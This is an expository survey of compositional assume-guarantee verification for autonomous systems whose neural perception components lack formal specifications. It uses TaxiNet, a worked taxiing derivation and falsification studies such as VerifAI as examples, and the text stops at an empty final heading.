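# Compositional verification of systems whose learned perception component has no formal specification

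## What does verifying a system piece by piece require of each piece?

Compositional verification is a method for proving that a large engineered system behaves correctly. Engineers verify each component separately against a formal specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of which behaviours are correct, and then combine the results into a proof about the whole system. The method grew out of work on computer programs in the late 1960s, and it suits components that people build to a written requirement. Many aircraft, cars and robots now also contain a perception component, which consists of a sensor, often a camera, and a neural network that turns the sensor's readings into estimates of the system's state, such as its position. Developers train the network on labelled examples, and usually nobody has written a formal specification for it, so the proof about the whole system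 lacks a result for the perception component.

Formal verification, whether or not the system is split into pieces, needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to prove. For a car with automatic emergency braking, the system model covers the brakes and their software, the environment model covers other road users, and the property could be that the car always keeps some minimum distance from any object ahead. A verification tool then checks whether the property holds in every execution that the two models allow. If it does not, the tool typically returns a counterexample, an execution that violates the property. A proof covers even the executions that no tester thought to try, which no number of simulations can match. However, it applies only to the models, so it does not cover driving in fog if the environment model leaves fog out.

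Model checking, an automated form of verification, explores every execution of a model. The work grows steeply with the number of components, because the tool has to consider combinations of their states. Ten components with 100 states each have up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combined states. If the tool can check each component by itself, it has only 1,000 states to visit in total. Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, in *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*, describe compositional verification as a "divide and conquer" answer to this state explosion.

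Verifying a system piece by piece is difficult because a component rarely has the desired property on its own. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer) gives the example of a component that shares a variable with the rest of a program, where conflicting accesses to the variable must never happen. The component always takes a lock before it touches the variable, yet a tool that checks it against every possible environment still finds a violation, because some environments touch the variable without taking the lock. The violation cannot occur in a program whose other parts all respect the lock. The useful result is therefore that the component meets the requirement provided that everything else takes the lock too.

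### The assume-guarantee rule

Assume-guarantee reasoning turns conditional results of this kind into results about whole systems. In the notation of Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system which contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. An assumption is a condition on the rest of the system. For two components M1 and M2, the simplest rule is:

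If ⟨A, M1, P⟩ and ⟨true, M2, A⟩, then ⟨true, M1 ‖ M2, P⟩.

The sign ‖ stands for two components running together, and "true" is the assumption that rules nothing out. The rule is that if M1 satisfies P under assumption A, and M2 satisfies A, then M1 and M2 together satisfy P. This holds because M2 satisfies A whatever surrounds it, so the combined system satisfies A, and the first premise then gives P. The proof does not require exploring the combined model.

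Proving the second premise is called discharging the assumption. Most of the difficulty is in choosing A, which must be strong enough for M1 to satisfy P but weak enough to be true of M2. For example, assuming that M2 never makes a mistake would make the first premise easy to prove but the second one false. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, call the search for good assumptions "typically a difficult manual process", although some tools can now generate them automatically.

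Using the guarantees of two components to discharge each other's assumptions is unsound without further conditions. Barringer and colleagues give a counterexample with two copies of a process that can perform action a and then b, or b and then a. The copies must take every action together, and the property is that a comes first. If we assume that one copy always starts with a, the other must too. Each copy therefore satisfies the property on the assumption that the other does, but both can still start with b. Sound circular rules rely on induction, for instance over time, so that correct behaviour up to one moment supports the proof about the next.

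The rule grew out of proofs about sequential programs. In 1969 Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* built on earlier work by Floyd and introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. Hoare's rule of composition joins two programs when the proven result of the first is the precondition of the second. Hoare pointed out that this approach lets a programmer replace any subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. Preconditions alone were not enough for concurrent programs, because these affect one another while they run. *Compositional Verification in Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (2000) credits Misra and Chandy, Jones, and Lamport with generalising preconditions in the early 1980s to assumptions about how the environment behaves.

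Designers of physical systems now usually speak of contracts, which state what a component assumes of its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) presents contracts as a response to the difficulty of integrating subsystems from many manufacturers. *ScenicProver* (2025), which describes a verification tool for systems with learned components, defines a contract as a pair (A, G) of assumption and guarantee, which an execution satisfies if A implies G. When A is false, the implication holds trivially, so a component can satisfy its contract while the system around it fails. The contract is therefore useful only once someone has shown that A holds.

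Păsăreanu and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car with a learned perception module that must stop at red lights. The property to verify is that whenever the light is red, the car's velocity reaches zero within three seconds. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that whenever the perception module outputs "red", the velocity reaches zero within three seconds. Engineers can verify that contract with standard tools. To get from the contract to the property, they also need a guarantee that the perception module outputs "red" whenever the light is red.

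*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still recommends contracts for the interface between neural perception and the rest of a vehicle or robot, but adds that a written contract is not in itself a formal guarantee.

### The closed loop and TaxiNet

A vehicle that steers by camera works in a cycle with four parts. The sensor captures an image. The perception network computes an estimate of the vehicle's state from the image, and the controller chooses a command on the basis of that estimate. The dynamics, meaning the physical motion of the vehicle, determine how the command changes the actual state, and the new state determines what the next image looks like. This cycle is a closed loop. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, express it in one equation, given here with c for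 the conditions that affect the image, such as light and weather:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), c)))

Here x is the actual state, h is the sensor and the network together, g is the controller and f is the dynamics. The output of each step feeds the next, so a wrong estimate produces a wrong command, which moves the vehicle to the state where the next estimate is made.

The assume-guarantee rule helps in choosing where to divide the loop. In their work on assumption generation, Păsăreanu and colleagues let M1 be the controller and the dynamics, for which engineers have code and equations, and let M2 be the sensor and the network. The only values that pass between M1 and M2 are the actual state, which the camera observes, and the estimated state, which the controller receives. An assumption that links M1 to M2 can therefore describe actual and estimated states without mentioning images.

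Their case study, and the standard example in this field, is TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Boeing developed the system for the Assured Autonomy project of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. A forward-facing camera sits on the right wing. According to *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), the network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. It outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, called the "cross-track error", and the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the centreline, called the "heading error". Despite their names, these numbers describe the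 aircraft's position and direction, not mistakes by the network. A handwritten controller uses them to steer the aircraft.

TaxiNet is a modest system by present standards. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) treats it as the baseline for vision-based taxiing and notes that its outputs are not enough to locate the aircraft on the airport. Its state is only two numbers, which is convenient for verification, and taxiing is still one of the two benchmarks in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

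The industrial partner in the 2023 studies supplied two safety properties. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, so that it never leaves the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline, because it would be hard to manoeuvre from a sharper angle. Both are system-level properties because they concern the aircraft's actual motion and do not mention the network or any other component. Such requirements can vary between studies of the same system. Fremont and colleagues used a much tighter limit, also from Boeing, of 1.5 metres from the centreline.

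### A worked derivation

A simplified taxiing problem is enough to run the rule from start to finish. Let x be the aircraft's actual offset from the centreline in metres, positive on one side and negative on the other. The network outputs x + e, where e is the estimation error. At each step the controller steers so as to remove half of the offset that the network has output, and wind or an uneven surface adds a disturbance w of at most 1 metre in either direction. The next offset is

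x′ = x − 0.5(x + e) + w.

In actual taxiing, the steering angle changes the aircraft's heading, and the heading then changes the offset. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) studies an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second, whose controller sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the estimated offset and θ the estimated heading error. The one-line equation omits the heading, so it covers only the 8-metre property, but the argument has the same form.

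In the rule, M1 is the equation, with e as an external input. M2 is the camera and the network, which determine e. The property P is that |x| ≤ 8 at every step.

With no assumption about e, M1 does not satisfy P. Suppose the aircraft is 8 metres to the right of the centreline and the network outputs 8 metres to the left, so that e = −16. The controller then steers the aircraft 4 metres further right, to 12 metres from the centreline, before any disturbance is added. If perception is perfect, so that e is always zero, an aircraft within 8 metres of the centreline is within 4 + 1 = 5 metres of it one step later, which leaves a wide margin.

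The assumption should lie somewhere between these cases. Take A to be that |e| ≤ 6 at every step. Multiplying out the equation gives x′ = 0.5x − 0.5e + w, and since the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes,

|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5|e| + |w| ≤ 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

An aircraft that is within 8 metres at one step is therefore within 8 metres at the next. By induction, an aircraft that starts on the taxiway stays there for any number of steps. This proves the first premise, ⟨A, M1, P⟩. The proof uses only algebra and covers every possible sequence of disturbances and of errors up to the limit. It also gives an example of what Miao and colleagues call a control invariant set, a region of safe states where, from every state, some command keeps the system in the region.

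Six metres is the largest uniform limit that works. With x = 8, e = −7 and w = 1, for example, the next offset is 8 − 0.5 + 1 = 8.5 metres, which puts the aircraft off the taxiway.

The figure depends only on the controller, the disturbance and the property. A gentler controller that removed a quarter of the estimated offset would give |x′| ≤ 6 + 0.25|e| + 1, which allows an error of only 4 metres. Under the tighter requirement of 1.5 metres, a controller that removes half the estimated offset could fail even with a perfect estimate. An aircraft 1.5 metres from the centreline, with a full metre of disturbance in the wrong direction, would end up at 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 metres, so making the network more accurate would not be enough. A controller that removed the whole estimated offset at each step would give |x′| ≤ |e| + 1, which allows an error of half a metre under the same requirement.

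For the original design there remains the second premise, ⟨true, M2, A⟩. In the notation of the loop, with h(x, c) for the offset that the network outputs, it comes to this:

|h(x, c) − x| ≤ 6 for every offset x from −8 to 8 and all conditions c in which the aircraft may taxi.

The restriction to offsets within 8 metres is valid because the proof is by induction. Whenever the camera takes an image, the earlier steps have already shown that the aircraft is on the taxiway. The reasoning is circular, but it is sound because each step relies only on what was proved for earlier times.

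Some facts about TaxiNet bear on the inequality without settling it. In the assumption-generation study, Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that the network's outputs are normalised to the safe range. For an aircraft on the taxiway, this caps the error at 16 metres, far above the limit of 6 metres. The closed-loop study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, which used 11,108 images, gives a mean absolute error of 1.185 metres for the offset. An average that low still allows errors above 6 metres on just under a fifth of the images, and a single bad estimate at the edge of the taxiway can be enough to push the aircraft off it. The average also does not limit the error on images outside the data set.

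Miao and colleagues observe that the established tools of control theory would apply to the rest of the loop if a learned estimator came with reasonable error bounds, but that YOLO and LaneNet, the two networks in their driving experiments, have no such specification. For the simplified aircraft, one line of algebra already completes the proof for the rest of the loop. The remaining proof concerns only the camera and the network. It must show that the estimated offset is never more than 6 metres from the actual one, from any position on the taxiway and in any light and weather in which the aircraft may taxi.

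## Why can a perception network not simply be given a specification?

The simplified aircraft's perception network must estimate a distance with an error of at most 6 metres. Engineers can specify this requirement precisely because they can measure the distance by other means. Many perception networks output something harder to define, such as whether there is a pedestrian in front of a car. To verify a pedestrian detector, an engineer would need a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian, and nobody has written one.

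Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list formal specification among five challenges for verifying systems with learned components. Their example is a module in an autonomous vehicle that distinguishes humans from other objects. They doubt that anyone can write a formal specification for such a component, because its task resembles a Turing test, in which success means matching human judgement. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that large systems need compositional verification, but that this requires a specification for each component, including perception.

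The difficulty comes from the task, not from the use of learning. Suppose a team wrote a pedestrian detector by hand, with explicit rules about outlines and limbs. The team could prove that the code follows the rules, but not that the rules pick out pedestrians. Someone on crutches is a pedestrian, and so is a child half hidden by a parked van, but a life-size figure on a poster is not. None of these facts is about pixel values. A neural network that sorts lists, by contrast, does have a specification, which is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes a similar contrast between ordinary programs, for which requirements such as termination come naturally, and neural networks, for which "it may appear unclear what correctness means".

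### Data as specification

When perception software is written by hand, its rules stand in for the missing definition, and people can at least read and dispute them. The developers of a network instead have a collection of labelled images, and often the labels are the only statement of what the network should output. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) call this "data as specification" in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. The data covers finitely many inputs, whereas a specification in the usual sense covers every possible input.

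Verification tools can extend labelled data slightly by treating every image in a small neighbourhood of a labelled image as having the same label. Geng and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The neighbourhoods that a tool could certify around the training images contained 0% of the test images. The network misclassifies some deliberately altered images that are closer to a training image than an ordinary new digit is. A certified neighbourhood must exclude those altered images, so it is too small to include the new digit. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls using data as specification an "extremely overfitted" way of learning a specification.

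Geng and colleagues propose deriving a specification from the network itself. For a network that classifies images of digits, they record which neurons are active and which are inactive on nearly all training images of each digit. A verification tool can then try to prove that the network assigns that digit to every image with the same activation pattern. Patterns verified this way covered up to 84% of the test images.

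However, a pattern describes how the network behaves, and the network can be wrong. When Geng and colleagues kept the neurons that were in the same state on at least 99% of the training images of a digit, 775 of the 980 test images labelled zero followed the pattern for zero, as did one image with a different label. If that label is right, a proof that the network outputs "zero" for every image with the pattern would also prove that it misclassifies this image. Geng and colleagues remark that writing a proper specification over the input images by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the task.

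### Three separate obstacles

"No specification" often stands for several different problems. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studies a network from the carmaker Audi that computes a vehicle's next waypoint. It separates the difficulty of describing the input images from that of analysing a network with up to millions of neurons. *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, 2024) likewise lists the lack of formal specifications alongside network size and sensitivity to small changes in the environment.

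Verifying a perception network against a specification can face three separate obstacles. There may be no statement of what the network should output, or no model of which images can occur. Even with both, the network may be too large to check.

TaxiNet is an example of a network whose correct output can be stated even though a model of its input images is missing. "The error is at most 6 metres" is a clear requirement, but it needs a set of images to apply to. One candidate is every image that the network can accept. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 520,000 digits. Almost all of them look like static. The requirement is meaningless for an image of static because the image shows no taxiway, so there is no actual offset to compare with the estimate.

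The 11,108 images of the TaxiNet study are at the other extreme. The requirement is meaningful for all of them, and a computer can check it by running the network on each one, but the next image from the camera will not be in the data set.

The proof needs a set that lies between these two, consisting of every image the camera could take while the aircraft taxis in permitted conditions. Nobody knows how to write this set down. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, call the mathematical description of realistic inputs "an unsolved challenge". *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* says that a camera has no closed-form description, meaning no formula that gives the image for a given state and conditions.

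Anyone using a statistical description of the images would also have to decide whether to trust it. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, proposes writing the verification problem as D, M ⊨ P, where M is the learned model, P the property, and D an explicit description of the data, including data the model has not yet seen. She notes that the assumptions in D may be the same ones used to build M. If developers overlooked wet tarmac when they collected the training images, they may well overlook it again when they write D, and the proof will then succeed without covering it. Wing suggests checking D by separate statistical methods, or starting with a description small enough for people to inspect and refining it.

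### Splitting the network into layers

Only the size of the network is a problem of computing power, and researchers have made clear progress on it. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that applies assume-guarantee reasoning inside a single network. Each layer of a network takes the output of the one before, so the tool can cut the network into consecutive subnetworks. With two subnetworks, the whole network satisfies the property if the first turns every allowed input into intermediate values within some range and the second turns every value within that range into an acceptable output.

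CoVeNN has to find a suitable range for each value passed between the two halves of the network. In a small example from the study, there are two such values. The network's two inputs lie between −2 and 2 and between −1 and 1, and the property is that the first output exceeds the second. A quick calculation gives ranges of −5 to 5 and −10 to 10 for the intermediate values, which are certain to contain the first half's outputs but too wide for the second half to satisfy the property. Running the first half on sample inputs gives −2 to 2 and −4 to 4, which are too narrow because some inputs produce values outside them. CoVeNN tries ranges in between and uses the verifier's answer to correct them. It ends with −4 to 4 and −7 to 7, for which it can prove both halves.

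Each proof involves only part of the network, so it needs less memory. Existing verification tools usually fail on deep networks because they run out of memory. Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 properties across seven networks, and it proved 95, compared with 14 for the best existing tool working on whole networks. The largest network had 110 layers and about 706,000 parameters, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties.

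However, CoVeNN takes the property as an input. All 140 properties in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* concern the effect of small changes to particular images, so stating them did not require defining a pedestrian or describing what a camera might see. With a faster computer or a better tool, an engineer could check more properties of TaxiNet, but would still have to decide which images the 6-metre requirement covers.

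### Robustness to small pixel changes

The properties in the CoVeNN study are local robustness properties, the kind that researchers verify most often. A network is locally robust at an image if its output stays the same whenever no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. For a network that outputs a number, the usual requirement is that the output changes by no more than some β. Researchers are interested in local robustness because of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The property is also convenient for verification because both the permitted changes and the required output are simple inequalities.

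Together with a label, robustness provides part of the taxiing proof. If TaxiNet is 2 metres off on a labelled image, and changes of up to ε move its output by at most 1 metre, then its error is at most 3 metres on every image in that neighbourhood that shows the same actual offset, well within the 6 metres. But if taxiway images are anything like handwritten digits, the next image will lie outside every certified neighbourhood.

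Without labels, robustness does not require the network to be accurate. A network that outputs zero for every image is perfectly robust. In the simplified taxiing loop, the controller would then never steer, and a steady disturbance of 1 metre per step would move the aircraft from the centreline to 9 metres away in nine steps.

Requiring a classifier to be robust around every image, instead of a chosen few, would force it to put all images in the same category. A long series of small pixel changes can turn any image into any other, and the requirement means that none of these changes can alter the category.

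In their survey of specifications, Seshia and colleagues add that some misclassifications matter more than others, so a failure of robustness may not affect the vehicle. The task determines which changes matter. In Wing's example, a system that identifies cars on the road should be robust to a dent in a car, but one that inspects new cars at the factory should not be.

The survey proposes "semantic robustness" as an improvement. It requires the network to give similar outputs for images of similar scenes, where similarity is judged by the positions of cars, people and other objects. This is closer to what a driver cares about than pixel differences are. However, it requires a renderer, a procedure that produces an image from a description of a scene, so the missing model of the images is still needed, and the network that always outputs zero still satisfies the property.

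### Agreement with ground truth from a simulator

A simulator makes it possible to require accuracy as well as stability, because it generates each image from a known state, which gives the correct answer, or ground truth, for that image. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) turns this into a general definition and disputes the idea that perception has no specification. Its specification consists of a state space, which contains all relevant states of the world, and an observation process, which maps those states to images. The network is correct if, for every state and every image the process can produce from it, the output agrees with the state to within a tolerance.

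The same work includes an algorithm, Tiler, that checks whether a network meets the definition. In its camera example, Tiler divides the infinitely many possible camera positions into a finite grid of small tiles. For each tile, it computes a region containing the images the camera could take from there, bounds the network's outputs over that region, and compares those bounds with the true values for the tile.

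This candidate comes closest to what the taxiing proof needs. If the state space included every offset from −8 to 8 metres and every permitted condition, and if the observation process matched the real camera, then a maximum error of 6 metres would discharge the assumption, and the aircraft would provably stay on the taxiway. The result depends on that match with the camera, because a proof about simulated images does not cover tyre marks or low sun that the simulator leaves out. *Generate and Verify* (2020) replaces the hand-written simulator with a trained network that produces images, but someone must still show that the network matches the camera.

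For pedestrians, the state space is also a problem. A simulator's list of objects includes labels for the pedestrians because a programmer added them. The resulting definition of "pedestrian" covers only the figures in the simulator's library.

### Consistency over time

A perception network in a vehicle processes a stream of images, and some of its errors can be spotted across the stream without knowing the right answer. If a pedestrian vanishes from the network's output for a tenth of a second and then reappears, the network has probably made an error. Partly for this reason, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) consider frame-by-frame evaluation inadequate. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, they introduce Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which can express requirements about where objects are in an image and how they change from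 one image to the next. For one part of the logic, a computer can check recorded data in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the length of the recording.

These requirements are formal specifications, and some can be checked without ground truth. But Hekmatnejad and colleagues use them to monitor recordings, and one recording that satisfies them does not prove that the next one will.

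A proof of consistency would also not be enough for safety. Suppose the taxiing network always outputs exactly 7 metres less than the true offset, so that it outputs 1 when the aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline. Its estimates then change by exactly as much as the aircraft's position does. If the aircraft starts on the centreline and a disturbance pushes it 1 metre in the positive direction at each step, the equation x′ = x − 0.5(x − 7) + 1 gives offsets of 4.5, 6.75, 7.875 and 8.4375 metres. The aircraft is off the taxiway on the fourth step, and comparing successive estimates would not have revealed the error.

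### Human performance as the standard

If human judgement defines perception tasks, one could try to measure that judgement and build the requirement from it. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, 2022) does this for changes to an image. If a change does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the network's. Hu collected data from about 2000 participants on eight common image transformations to find out how much change people can tolerate. A computer can automatically check the resulting requirements. One kind requires correct answers to remain correct under the change, and the other requires only that the answer stays the same.

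This replaces an arbitrary ε with a limit that has some justification, and it includes changes that alter every pixel yet leave the content obvious to a person. It therefore captures more of what people mean by recognising an object than pixel robustness does. However, it is still only loosely connected to safety. The requirement does not apply when fog hides a pedestrian from people too, but the car must still avoid the pedestrian. A network that misses a pedestrian in both the original and the transformed image also meets the requirement, because its answer stays the same. And the data come from image recognition experiments, so they do not determine how many metres of error a controller can tolerate.

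### Specifications in words

More recent work uses models trained on images and text to supply the missing vocabulary. Mangal and colleagues designed a language in which a developer can write, for instance, that if the network classifies an image as a truck, then the concept "wheels" is more strongly present in the image than the concept "ears". A developer can also require the network to output "truck" or "car" if an image contains the concepts "metallic" and "wheels" but not "ears".

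Mangal and colleagues define the concepts precisely using CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. CLIP converts images and sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that the embeddings of an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The strength of "wheels" in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's embedding and the average embedding of several captions about wheels.

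The network was ResNet18, an image classifier with ten categories and 96.73% accuracy on the test images. A proof about all of ResNet18 and all of CLIP would be far too large, so Mangal and colleagues fitted a linear conversion from ResNet18's internal embeddings to CLIP's. This left only the conversion and the last layer of ResNet18 to analyse, and a solver could check each requirement in a few seconds. For each class, they found the smallest and largest value of each number in the embedding across the class's images, then checked every embedding within those limits. This is a workable substitute for the set of realistic images, although it can include embeddings that no real image produces and miss some that a new image would.

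Mangal and colleagues state that a proof of this kind is sound only relative to the vision-language model's interpretation of the concepts. In one of their examples, ResNet18 classified a picture of a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the picture correctly when given it directly, but when CLIP's classifier received ResNet18's embedding through the linear conversion, it also classified the picture as a ship. A check that reads the concepts from the network's own embedding can therefore repeat the network's mistake and find the features of a ship in a picture of a plane.

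*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses other trained networks as the specification. It suggests that regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV might supply these reference networks. A proof would then show that a carmaker's network agrees with the reference network on the inputs considered. This could help set a minimum standard, but the reference network has no formal specification either, so someone would have to establish by testing that it is good enough to serve as a reference.

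*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) develops robustness verification further for networks that locate several key points in an image, using specifications that treat the points jointly. Such specifications suit a controller that uses all the points together better than a separate tolerance for each point does. The paper also observes that most methods for verifying neural networks treat the network in isolation.

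### Is a partial specification enough?

A good reply to the argument of Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry is that the assume-guarantee rule only requires an assumption about perception strong enough to make the system safe, which can be much easier to state than correctness in every respect. The simplified taxiing controller tolerates errors of up to 6 metres, so its designers do not have to specify what makes an image look like a taxiway. Similarly, a car that brakes for any large solid object in its path needs a guarantee that perception reports such objects early enough and locates them accurately enough. Timing and position error are physical quantities, so this guarantee can be stated without defining "pedestrian".

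This reply succeeds for quantities that engineers can measure, but it works less well when the right action depends on an object's category. A car should brake hard for a child but perhaps not for an empty cardboard box of the same size, and it must stop for a red traffic light but not for a red advertisement. The reply also supports only those partial specifications that imply the system-level property. Robustness, consistency over time and agreement with human judgement are partial specifications, but a network can satisfy each of them and still steer the aircraft off the taxiway.

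Industry already manages without complete specifications, but its methods do not support a proof. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said it was "quite hard to have very precise or detailed specifications for all functions". The engineer's team relied on high-level metrics for things like safety and traffic comfort. Another interviewee described running several detection algorithms in parallel, so that the requirement on each could be reasonable. Like TaxiNet's average error, a good score on such a metric is little evidence of how the system performs on the worst image.

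Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry think it may be unnecessary to specify the learned component formally, and recommend specifying the behaviour of the entire system instead. For testing the network, they think a "likely specification" inferred from examples could be sufficient. The later survey *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* discusses earlier work that derived constraints on a network's inputs from system-level requirements. It describes these constraints as guidance on where to look for failures, not as a specification of the network.

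## Can dangerous failures be found without specifying the network?

Seshia and colleagues advise engineers to specify the whole system instead of the learned component. A rule for a whole car, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object, is easy to state precisely, and the network then needs no requirement of its own. An error in the network's output is dangerous only if it makes the car break the rule.

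A computer can search for dangerous errors by simulating the closed loop under many different conditions and checking whether each run violates a given rule. This is called falsification. To guide the search, falsification tools turn the rule into a number. For example, if the distance to an obstacle must always exceed δ metres, *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) uses the smallest value of "distance minus δ" during the run. This number, called the robustness of the run, is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size is the margin. (Local robustness to pixel changes is a different concept.) The tool then searches for conditions that make the number negative.

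The difficulty is that the conditions include the camera images, and there are far too many possible images to search directly.

### Perfect and always-wrong stand-ins

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, make the search smaller by leaving out the images at first. They consider a network that reports whether there is a vehicle ahead. Since it has only two possible answers, they can replace it with a perfect classifier or an always-wrong one. Neither needs an image, because the simulator already has the right answer.

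The method starts by simulating the system with the perfect classifier from many starting conditions, such as different speeds and distances. If the car collides even then, perception is not to blame, and the method reports the failure straight away. It then repeats the simulations with the always-wrong classifier. The starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the always-wrong one form the region of uncertainty:

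U_rou = U⁺ \ U⁻

Here U⁺ is the set of starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier, U⁻ is the set that are safe with the always-wrong classifier, and \ removes the second set from the first.

A calculation shows how such a region arises. Suppose a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. Its radar detects obstacles within 30 metres, its camera should detect them further away, and a stationary vehicle is 60 metres ahead. At 15 metres per second the car needs 22.5 metres to stop, so the radar is enough. At 25 metres per second it needs 62.5 metres and collides whatever the camera detects. Only the start at 20 metres per second is in the region of uncertainty, because the car then needs 40 metres and stops in time if the camera detects the vehicle at once, but collides if only the radar detects it.

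The method next looks for images that the network misclassifies, searching only those that correspond to starting conditions in the region. This step runs the network without simulating the car. When it finds a misclassified image, the method simulates the full system with the real network from the matching starting condition. A collision is a counterexample for the actual system. If there is no collision, the method updates the region and continues until it finds a counterexample or runs out of computing time.

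### The emergency braking study

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia tested the method on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The car started 0 to 60 metres behind a stationary vehicle, travelling at 0 to 40 mph, and the property to check was that the two never collide. Radar measured the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relied on a camera and an image classifier, and it entered a warning mode when the classifier detected a vehicle. The region of uncertainty therefore contained only starting distances above 30 metres.

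The classifier was AlexNet, a network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. To generate test images, the researchers placed a car on a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They knew the right answer for every image because they had added the car themselves. They ran AlexNet on 1,000 evenly spread combinations and interpolated between the results to map where the network was likely to fail. The map's predictions differed from AlexNet's results on about 9% of 300 further images. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, perhaps because its training data contained too few of them.

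The map then helped to choose full simulations. At low brightness, AlexNet often missed a car that was near the middle of the road and 40 metres away. The researchers therefore simulated a start at 25 mph and 40 metres with such an image, and the result was a collision. They reported these six cases:

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
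| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | safe |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | safe |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | safe |

For this property, robustness is the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run. Starting at 28 mph and 50 metres away, the simulated car never came closer than 9.93 metres to the stationary vehicle, despite the misclassification. Starting at 25 mph and 40 metres away, it travelled 24.6 metres past the stationary vehicle's position.

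Another test supports the view that the misclassified images caused the collisions. The researchers repeated the run from 27 mph and 45 metres but moved the vehicle ahead from the middle of the road to the side, where their map predicted that AlexNet would detect it. Robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09.

Another network, Inception-v3, failed to detect a car 4.88 metres away, but this made no difference because the system does not use the camera at that distance. A test of the network by itself would have counted this error the same as missing a car at 40 metres.

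A later version of the paper adds an experiment with a simulated car that brakes for cows. The car's network classified 95% of the validation images correctly. The experiment skipped the stand-ins and varied the cow's position, its rotation and the redness of the picture. In most of the simulations that used misclassified images, the car hit the cow.

### VerifAI and Scenic

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a general toolkit for this kind of search. The user supplies a system that a simulator can run, a model of its environment and a system-level property. VerifAI chooses a scene, the simulator runs it, and a monitor computes the robustness. Some search methods spread their tests evenly regardless of earlier results, while others concentrate on conditions that have come close to failure. Researchers have also begun to use language models for the search, as in *Large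 Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

Users can describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language for scenes. A Scenic program can specify, for example, that one car blocks a lane at a random position and another stands 5 to 8 metres behind it. Each run produces a different scene that fits the description. VerifAI therefore searches over positions, colours and weather instead of pixels, and the simulator renders the images. A recent benchmark for autonomous driving, *ScenicRules* (2026), is built on Scenic.

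In one test of VerifAI, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. A network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes when that distance fell below 15 metres. VerifAI found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Seshia describes another failure in this scenario, in which the network estimated the distance as 14.5 metres when it was 30. He suggests either retraining the network on such images or redesigning the controller, whose assumptions the error violated.

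### Testing TaxiNet

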